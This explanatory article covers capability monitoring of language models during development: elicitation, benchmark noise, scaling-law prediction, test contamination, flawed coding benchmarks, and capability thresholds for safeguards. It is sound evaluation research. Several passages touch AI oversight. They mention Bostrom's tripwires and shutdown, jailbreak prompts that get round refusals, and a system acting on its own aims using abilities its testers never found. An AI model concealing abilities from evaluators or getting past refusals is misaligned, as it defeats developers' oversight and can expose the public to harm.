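# Using capability monitoring to guide AI design, and whether observation can detect emerging intelligence

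## What is capability monitoring, and what does it observe?

Capability monitoring is the practice of measuring what an AI system can do while its developers are still building it, and of using the measurements to decide how to go on. The decision may be a routine one, such as which texts to train on, or a drastic one, such as whether to stop. Two questions run through the subject. Which observations deserve to steer a design? And can anyone tell, from watching what a system does, how intelligent it has become? (Intelligence here means some general ability across many tasks, and researchers dispute whether one scale can capture it.)

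Most of the work concerns large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text, and software then turns the scores into written answers. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the training data. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. To find out what a checkpoint can do, they usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. During the test, software called a harness supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions.

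### The loop

In outline, developers train for a while, test a checkpoint, decide what the result means, change something in the design and test again. Deciding what the result means is the hard part, because many things besides the model go into a score. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, write the score on a benchmark as

*s* = *M*(*D*, *π*, *δ*, *ρ*, *f*) + *ε*

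Here *f* is the model, *D* is the set of test items, *π* is how each item is presented to the model, *δ* is the method of choosing words from the model's scores, and *ρ* is the rule for finding and marking the answer. *M* is the procedure that combines them, and *ε* is noise. The formula is a reminder that any of these can cause a low score, and is not meant for calculation.

In one case, the three authors, who work at Baidu, continued training an existing checkpoint. Nearly every benchmark improved, but the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost 47 per cent, to 25.14. When the team looked at the outputs, they found that the model had often written the correct answer and then carried on writing. The training set-up had left the end-of-text marker out of what the model learned from, so the model no longer learned when to stop. The team restored that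 signal without changing the data, and the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training. From the score alone, the obvious conclusion would have been that the model had become worse at reasoning and needed more reasoning material in its training data.

In Li and colleagues' other case, the data really were at fault. The starting checkpoint solved almost none of the problems on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Li and colleagues sorted the problems by the operations needed to solve them and found that the failures clustered in particular combinations of operations such as counting, comparing and checking boundary cases. They then added synthetic training examples matched to those combinations. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 6.67 to 26.67 per cent on the 2025 competition, and from zero to 26.67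 per cent on the 2026 one.

This is one company's preprint about its own models, and its authors chose the two cases because they go in opposite directions. Two cases chosen this way show that the loop can work, but not how often it does.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of capability monitoring, called "tripwires", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary from the same year, developers would test a system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crossed some boundary. They could test its behaviour, ability or content. Bostrom listed tripwires among several ways to limit what an AI can do. He turned to these methods because he thought developers could not be sure an AI would do as they wished just by watching its behaviour. This reasoning is slightly at odds with the use of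 tripwires, which are also a way of watching the AI.

Nine years later Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, set out something closer to a working routine. They wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping someone acquire weapons, and separately for a model's propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. Testing would start before a large training run, on weaker models that might give early warning, then continue at regular intervals during the run and go on after release. If the results were worrying, the developer could study the cause, change the architecture, the data or the training tasks, train a smaller model instead, or delay or pause the run. They also warned that a change should fix the underlying problem and not just improve scores on existing tests, which is also a temptation for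 anyone running the loop at Baidu's level of detail.

The meaning of "tripwire" has since changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, used the word for an ability that would oblige a developer to act under an "if-then" commitment made in advance. Many developers now use the term "capability threshold" for a level of ability, fixed beforehand, at which they have said they will act. The same publication proposed backing up tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. One example was testing whether a model could guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Most tests at the time were far easier, so a model's failure was reassuring but a pass was hard to interpret.

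### Capability and performance

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers usually judge whether a model has a capability by whether it carries out tasks that supposedly require it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think this approach is too hasty. On their account, a model that would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried" has the capability to do it. Performance is what the model did on a given test, and it can differ from capability for many reasons.

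Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 47 × 86 and lets it reply with only a number. It answers 4,132, which is wrong. She asks again and lets it write out its steps. It calculates that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then adds them to get 4,042, which is right. The model's parameters are the same both times. If the second method also works on a few hundred other pairs of two-digit numbers, the model can multiply two-digit numbers, and the first test failed to show this. The written reasoning before the answer is called a chain of thought. Elicitation is the general term for trying to bring out a system's best performance, whether by prompts, tools, more computation or extra training.

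Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a minimal sense. An output counts as an attempt at multiplication if multiplication is the best explanation of it. They propose checking whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, such as 47 becoming 48, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as "what is" becoming "work out". A wrong answer can pass this check, since attempts can fail. In their example of a correct answer that fails it, a model is instructed to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 + 34. The model would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add. Memorised answers raise the same problem on a larger scale. Harding and Sharadin cite work on causal reasoning which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the test set.

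The distinction matters most when a model refuses a request. Developers commonly train models on human preferences to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves the ability in place, since a little further training or a clever prompt can bring the behaviour back. If so, a refusal is poor evidence of inability. Similarly, a filter that blocked every harmful output would make the deployed system unable to produce one, but the model inside it would be as able as before. A designer who adds a filter should therefore test the whole system to see whether the filter works, and the bare model to see what would happen if the filter failed.

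The definition has a known difficulty with a model whose safety training is so thorough that no prompt could get it to try a task. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin admit the problem and are unsure whether there is a definite answer to what would happen if such a model tried. They suggest also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would bring about the result. The case is hypothetical for now.

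"Reliably" also has to be defined with a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of success is above a set lower bound, which excludes lucky guesses. Where to set the bound depends on what the measurement is for. In the Baidu mathematics result, a problem counts as solved if one attempt in 128 is correct. A model with a 1 per cent chance on each independent attempt would solve such a problem about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). That model would be useless as a mathematics tutor, but 1 per cent might be enough for breaking into a computer if the attacker could run the model all night and see at once which attempt had worked. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that, for some harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern.

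### Why a failed test settles less than a passed one

Harding and Sharadin's full definition requires that the model reliably succeed, when it tries, under *some* set of conditions. An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one such set. To show that the model lacks it, she would have to test every prompt, tool and setting that anyone might use, which is impossible. (There is also a formal proof of this point.) Claims that a capability is completely absent are therefore much harder to support than claims that it is present.

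Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the most it can do. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a computer security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, programming errors in which data spill past the memory reserved for them. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model a new harness, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt, about fourteen times as many, and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone who had designed safeguards around the first figure would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

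Barnett and Thiergart also write that a success "conclusively" establishes a capability, which seems slightly too strong. The claim holds for a working attack on a program that is new to the model, which is hard to produce by accident, but not for a correct answer to a multiple-choice question that may have been in the training data. They do caution that a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. A passed test is good evidence of the ability once the evaluator has ruled out memorization and luck, and even then mainly for tasks like those tested.

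A test that finds no dangerous abilities is still some evidence of safety if the testers tried hard enough. Where the worry is misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, and they can train it further on the dangerous task. If they still fail, an amateur with ordinary access probably will too. This argument no longer holds if attackers steal the model's parameters, and Barnett and Thiergart think the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of the standard it requires. It also offers little reassurance about a system that acts on aims of its own, since such a system might use abilities that its testers never found.

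So a low score means little without a record of how the testers got it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says this record should include how the evaluators accessed the model, what settings and tools they used, how much text or how many queries they allowed and, where relevant, what hardware they used. The detail that mattered for the 5 per cent figure from CyberSecEval 2 was the harness.

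## Which measurements help a developer choose how to build a model?

A developer can use a score with a good track record to judge the model she tested, but most design decisions concern a model that does not exist yet. Training a large language model costs so much that nobody trains one 25 times to compare 25 collections of text. Instead, developers train a small, cheap model with each option and build the large model with the option that worked best. They choose training data this way, as well as the architecture (how the parts of the model fit together) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

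To help a developer choose between design options, a metric needs to rank them in the same order for small models as for large ones. It doesn't need to measure anything deep. Checking that the rankings match requires training large models with every option, including those that lost at small size. Developers have usually trained one large model with the winning option and, if it did well, assumed that the choice was right.

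### Ranking data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Allen Institute for AI, compared 25 "data recipes", which were well-known public collections of text and variants that differed in filtering, mixing and the removal of duplicates. They trained models on every recipe, including those that performed worse, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random seeds for each combination of recipe and size, where a seed fixes the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. This produced 1,050 models, and the whole project used about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. The repeats were necessary because the seed alone can affect a model's scores. For some recipes, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on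 most tasks.

The team scored every model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and defined the better of two recipes as the one with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters. They then counted how often the small models had pointed to the better recipe. This is the decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = (1/|*P*|) × Σ 𝟙[ sign(*ŷ*_A − *ŷ*_B) = sign(*y*_A − *y*_B) ]

*P* is the set of all pairs of recipes (A, B), and |*P*| is the number of pairs. *y* is a recipe's real score at large size, and *ŷ* is the score predicted from small models. Each term in the sum is 1 if the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

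Suppose small models trained on four recipes, W, X, Y and Z, score 41, 38, 36 and 30, and large models trained on the same recipes score 62, 55, 57 and 49. The small models' scores put five of the six possible pairs of recipes in the same order as the large models' scores, with only X and Y reversed, so the decision accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83.

DataDecide simply ranked the 25 recipes by their scores at 150 million parameters, which gave a decision accuracy of about 80 per cent. This means the ranking put about 60 of the 300 pairs of recipes in the wrong order, but it took relatively little computation. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the computation for a run grows with the square of the model's size. A 150-million-parameter run therefore takes roughly 2 per cent of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run, and trying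 all 25 recipes at the smaller size takes little more than half the computation of one large run.

A more elaborate method is to fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results at several small sizes and extend it to the large size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight scaling-law methods, which at best matched a single-size ranking that used the same amount of computation. In principle, scaling laws should work better, because a ranking at one size always misses crossovers, where a recipe that starts behind overtakes another as the models grow. The recipes' trend lines did cross frequently, but real crossovers were hard to tell from noise. A better method might still exploit them.

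The computation needed to predict rankings depended heavily on the benchmark. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the large model. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, only unfinished runs of the large models themselves predicted the result with better than trivial accuracy.

The scoring method also mattered. Under accuracy, a model gets credit only if it rates the correct answer above all the others. If one small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20 per cent and another gives it 5 per cent, and both get the question wrong, both score zero, although the first is much closer to being right. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the average probability of the correct answer, they could predict over 80 per cent of the pairs on several benchmarks with 0.01 per cent of the large model's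 computation. These included HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming tasks on which small models' accuracy was almost useless. Continuous measures like this one were at least as good as accuracy at small sizes, but closer to full size, accuracy was better than the simple probability.

One of the best predictors adds up the probabilities a model assigns to all the listed answers, right and wrong, so it cannot show whether the model can identify the correct one. The team suggests that it may reflect how much text on the subject was in the model's training data. It can therefore help a developer choose data, although it is a very poor measure of capability.

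*DataDecide* tested only one ratio of data to parameters, and all ten of its main benchmarks were multiple-choice, which limits how far its results apply. Its largest models had 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so it leaves open whether a model of that size would be as good a guide to one several hundred times larger.

A smaller example comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected examples. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven recipes at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The same five recipes scored highest at both sizes, but in a different order. The smaller model's ranking matched the larger model's on seven of the ten pairs among those five. One of the three mismatches was between two recipes only 0.02 points apart at the larger size, so choosing the wrong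 one would have made practically no difference. Another would have led a developer to choose a recipe that scored 2.5 points lower. A developer should look at the size of these gaps as well as decision accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally.

The settings of the small models can also distort the ranking, since a recipe may do badly only because the learning rate did not suit it. Tuning the settings separately for every recipe would take a lot of compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) proposes training the small models with a very low learning rate, and finds that their rankings then agree better with those of well-tuned large models. Its explanation is that, at such low rates, the ranking depends mostly on how similar the training text is to the text used for checking. If so, the choice of checking text strongly affects which recipe ranks highest.

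### Signal and noise

DataDecide shows that some benchmarks are better guides than others, but a developer cannot afford 1,050 models to find out which. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, proposed a cheaper check, based on two quantities. The signal of a benchmark is how far it spreads models apart:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

The scores come from the final checkpoints of a set of models that used similar amounts of computation. The noise is how much one model's score wobbles near the end of its training:

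noise = standard deviation of the last *n* checkpoints' scores / their mean

The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. Noise also comes from other sources, such as the random seed. The team trained 20 extra models to measure this other noise and found that it correlated closely with the variation between late checkpoints. That variation takes almost no extra work to measure, because developers save the checkpoints anyway.

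A benchmark that separates models by fewer points can still be the better guide if its scores are less noisy, as two invented benchmarks show. On the first, four models score 30, 38, 42 and 50. The mean is 40 and the spread is 20, so the signal is 20/40, or 0.5. Late checkpoints of a typical model vary around 40 with a standard deviation of 4, so the noise is 4/40, or 0.1, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 5. On the second benchmark, the models score 58, 59, 61 and 62, so the signal is only 4/60, or about 0.067. But late checkpoints vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the noise is about 0.0033 and the ratio is 20. On the first benchmark, the 4-point gap between the two middle models is no larger than the normal variation between late checkpoints of one model.

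Heineman and colleagues tested the idea on the DataDecide models, using those with 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy, but their ratio did, with an R² of 0.63. A straight-line fit on the ratio therefore accounts for about 63 per cent of the variation in decision accuracy. This is a strong relationship, but it comes from one family of models.

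The same team tried three ways of improving the ratio. The simplest was to average the scores of several late checkpoints, which raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. They also discarded noisy parts of a benchmark. On MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, the 16 subjects with the best ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than the full set. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 per cent of the questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

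The largest gains came from replacing the usual score with bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better. For both scores, the table shows the ratio at 1 billion parameters and the accuracy of decisions made with 150-million-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
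|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The mathematics rows need some care because Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy applies the same measure to the small and the large models. The 90 per cent for Minerva MATH therefore seems to mean that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, but a developer usually wants to know how many problems the large model will solve. When Magnusson and colleagues used small models' answer probabilities to predict large models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, their decisions were close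 to chance. When they predicted the large models' answer probabilities instead, decision accuracy rose above 80 per cent. Part of the improvement, at least in mathematics, therefore comes from predicting something easier.

A high ratio also cannot show that a benchmark measures the right thing. A test of how well models remember last year's answers could have a large spread in scores and very little noise, yet not help a developer choose how to build a model.

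### From computation to loss to accuracy

Sometimes a developer wants to know what the large model will score, and a ranking is not enough. The usual method takes two steps and goes by way of the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not trained on. In the version used in DataDecide, the steps are

*L*(*C*) = *A* / *C*ᵅ + *E*

Acc(*L*) = *a* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

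*C* is the amount of computation and *L* is the loss. As *C* grows, the loss falls towards a floor, *E*, at a rate governed by α. The second equation turns loss into accuracy, using an S-shaped curve that starts from about the level of guessing and is steepest at *L*₀. The other letters stand for numbers that the developer fits to her small models. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses the same kind of two-step law to compare datasets, based on models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

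As an invented example, let *A* = 1, α = 0.1 and *E* = 2, and measure computation in multiples of the smallest run. That run has a loss of 3. A run with 1,024 times the computation has a loss of 2.5, since 1,024 to the power of 0.1 is 2. For the second step, let *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.25, *k* = −8 and *L*₀ = 2.5. The small model then scores 26 per cent, barely above guessing on four-option questions, and the large one scores 62.5 per cent. If the developer overestimates the floor *E* by 0.1, she will predict a loss of 2.6 and an accuracy of 48 per cent for the large model, so a small error in the first step makes the predicted accuracy 14 points too low.

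Scores on real benchmarks often don't follow such a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Almost by definition, extrapolation can't predict an ability that appears abruptly. The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

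Some of the irregularity came from the experiments rather than the tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, for instance, rose and fell in one project's results but followed a clean curve in another's. The second project's questions had more answer choices, among other differences. Lourie, Hu and Cho used existing data from these two projects, so the 39 per cent describes those experiments and may not hold for others.

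*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more favourable results. It fits accuracy directly to computation and predicts the accuracy of larger models with an average error below 3 percentage points. Its largest models used at most 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit, and the fit excludes every run that scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. These conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. Prediction works for modest increases in computation once small models have begun to succeed, but developers would most like to predict the effect of much larger increases before that point.

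*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving small models hints. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of hinting, even for models that score almost nothing unaided. A law fitted to both model size and amount of hinting predicts large models' unaided accuracy, whereas a law fitted to the same models without hints overestimates it.

A developer choosing an architecture may be able to skip the accuracy step and compare models by loss alone. As long as the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, whatever their size or design. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and argue that very small models are better guides than their reputation suggests. However, they found that small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. A badly tuned one can therefore make a good design look bad. Only 7.9 per cent of combinations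 of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. When the team tried 4 combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate.

They tested their method on an old question about transformers, the standard architecture for language models: whether to place the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range, before or after each main block. Placing them before the blocks performed better at the sizes tested and was easier to tune. The extrapolated curves were less clear. Placing the layers after the blocks appeared to perform better eventually if each design's curve could level off at its own floor, but not if both shared a floor. The team trusted the results near the tested sizes more. The field had already settled on placing the layers before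 the blocks, so the experiment was a fair but not blind check of the method.

They say the method does not work for choosing data, because loss no longer predicts ability once the data changes. Developers most often want to choose data, and they have to use benchmarks for that.

### When the benchmark steers the design

Choosing data by benchmark scores also changes what the scores mean. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training. A developer does this openly if she adds practice questions in the test's format. She may also do it without noticing if she tries several data recipes and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, which is the procedure DataDecide evaluates. The researchers do not consider this cheating, but it makes comparisons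 misleading because some models have had more practice than others.

They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, grouped by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. For the same amount of computation, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same additional training on about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

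This alone would not prove that practice caused the gaps, so they also produced similar gaps on purpose by training some of the older models on the practice material. Those models pulled ahead of the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead vanished once all of them had trained on the material. Another experiment changed only the question format. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when they were scored by which answer they gave the highest probability, but they led by more than 11 points when they had to pick a letter from a list of options. On MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared when the list was removed, so much of what had looked like greater knowledge was skill at multiple-choice tests.

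Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that a model's score after the extra training is the more useful one, because developers nearly always train such base models further before using them. This seems right for a developer choosing a model to build on, even if the extra training hides some real differences between models. The argument is less convincing as a judgment about progress in general, because the study's main comparisons cover only two benchmarks, and the newer models included small ones that matched much larger predecessors and are cheaper to run.

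Leaked test items are a more familiar problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how information about a test can reach a model. Training and test items may come from the same source or be near-duplicates. Paraphrased test questions get past filters that look for matching text. Even when no test item is in the training data, information can leak if developers check successive versions against the same held-out set and keep whichever scores best, because each check reveals a little about that set.

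Developers who check for overlap between training and test data now look for more than exact matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is practical for a small training set that the developers wrote themselves, but far harder for one that includes a large part of the public internet.

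SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a metric failing as a guide to development. Developers widely used this set of 500 real software problems to track progress in programming. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI made the set in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark, and had three experts check each candidate problem. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

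They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Most often, the tests required details that the description did not mention. In one problem, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name programmers could only guess, and many correct solutions failed because they didn't use it. OpenAI had picked these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, so it would have been hard for a model without inside knowledge to score much above 84 per cent.

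Some models already knew details of the benchmark's problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its chain of thought referred to the later software version in which a required detail first appeared. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown. The effect could still mislead developers who use the score to choose training data, because a model trained on more of these projects' code and release notes would appear better at programming, even if it were not.

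OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated review with a researcher's final judgement had found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had found 249. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

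### Keeping a metric useful

New tasks that have never been public are the most direct remedy. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced programmers write from scratch over ones assembled from old code. It also cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Writing such tasks is slow and expensive, and outsiders can't easily check a private test. A private set also becomes less informative if its owner uses it for every decision. A developer can slow this decline by using one set for everyday choices and reserving another for the most important ones, such as which of the last two recipes to use for the large model.

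When fresh tasks are impractical, a developer can give every candidate the same practice before the test, which removes at least the advantage of having practised more. This requires suitable practice material and some extra computation, though very little compared with the original training.

Using several metrics is safer than using one only if they can go wrong in different ways. MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag cover different subjects, but in multiple-choice form all three favoured the newer models for the same reason. A better set might combine the probability of correct answers, a test in which the model writes out its solution, and a few tasks from a field that wasn't used to choose the data. If a recipe improves one of these but not the others, the developer should read some of the outputs before trusting the result. The Baidu team found its missing end-of-text marker this way, and reading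 outputs costs much less than training another model.

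## Which findings should change a design, add safeguards or stop training?

Choosing the second-best data recipe makes a model slightly worse, but mistakes in larger decisions, such as whether to release a model or keep training it, can harm people outside the company. Each of these decisions depends on a different fact about the system, so no single score is enough to make them all. The table pairs each decision with the most directly relevant finding and one that is easily mistaken for it. A model's parameters are usually called "weights" when the concern is that someone might steal them.

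| Decision | Finding that bears on it | Finding that is easy to mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to leave out | Small models trained without the data lose the dangerous ability and keep the useful ones | The finished model refuses questions on the subject |
| Which tools and how much autonomy to grant | How often the system oversteps its instructions on long tasks with those tools | The system can state the rules correctly |
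| How well to guard the weights | What the bare model can do after an expert has removed its safety training | The filters block most harmful requests |
| Which features to restrict | How much a feature adds to what a likely attacker can already do | The model scores well on an exam in the subject |
| Whether to release | How the whole system, safeguards included, holds up against determined attackers | The bare model has no dangerous ability that testers could find |
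| Whether to continue training | Whether the next stage could produce abilities that the company cannot contain | The present checkpoint does no harm in ordinary use |

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters, so strong filters don't reduce the need to guard the weights. To decide whether to exclude suspect texts from the training data, a developer can compare small models trained with and without them, but she has to do this before the expensive training run or pay for that run twice. If the small models fail the dangerous task with or without the texts, the probability they assign to correct answers is more informative than their accuracy, as it was for choosing recipes.

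A developer can restrict a feature without removing it for everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes releasing one model in two forms. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

### When a test is worth running

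A test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. This standard rules out some tests that look respectable.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her model has a dangerous ability. Adding safeguards would mean a loss of 1 unit and would prevent the harm completely. Releasing a dangerous model without them would mean a loss of 20 units. With no test, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, so she should add them. Safeguards are worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 1/20, or 5 per cent.

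Now someone offers her a test that detects the ability in 70 per cent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of those that don't. After an alarm she would add safeguards, which she was going to do anyway. If the test finds nothing, the probability of danger is

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 7.3%

This is still above 5 per cent, so she should add the safeguards even after a pass, which means the test does not change her decision. If she left the safeguards off after a pass, she would be worse off than if she had never tested. Her expected loss would be 1.38, made up of 0.18 for safeguards after alarms and 1.2 for harm from dangerous models that passed.

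If the test instead detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, the probability of danger after a pass is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6 per cent, so she can leave the safeguards off. It raises an alarm 22 per cent of the time, which adds 0.22 in expected safeguard costs, and misses a dangerous model 2 per cent of the time, which adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. Her expected cost falls from 1 to 0.62, so she should pay up to 0.38 for the test. With these numbers, a test is useful only if it detects more than 80 per cent of dangerous models.

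A mediocre test can be a good reason to add safeguards even if it is a bad reason to remove them. If the developer starts with a 2 per cent chance of danger, the expected harm is only 0.4, so she would normally skip the safeguards. An alarm from the weaker, 70 per cent test would raise the probability to about 22 per cent, enough for her to add them. Testing cuts her expected loss from 0.4 to about 0.18.

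In practice nobody knows the detection rate, because too few models are known to be dangerous to measure it, and it drops further when testers fail to bring out an ability. But a developer can at least write down beforehand which result would change her mind. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, shows a step in this direction. The list separates the evaluations used for each capability threshold from others labeled "informational".

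Anthropic's biology tests show the difficulty. A model crosses the company's CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. To assess Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports made with the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have reversed the decision. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether the exercise could have led to a different decision.

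### What each kind of evidence can support

Question sets are the easiest evidence to collect, but they support the fewest conclusions. They can show what a model knows, or how it responds to a certain kind of request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often models refused requests for forbidden help with hacking that used "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model is harder to jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that an attacker would fail, since attackers can try again. If each of 20 different prompts had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would work about 83 per cent of the time. OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts.

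Agent tasks come closer to real use. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test agents. The agent has to find its way from machine to machine and steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can score partial progress.

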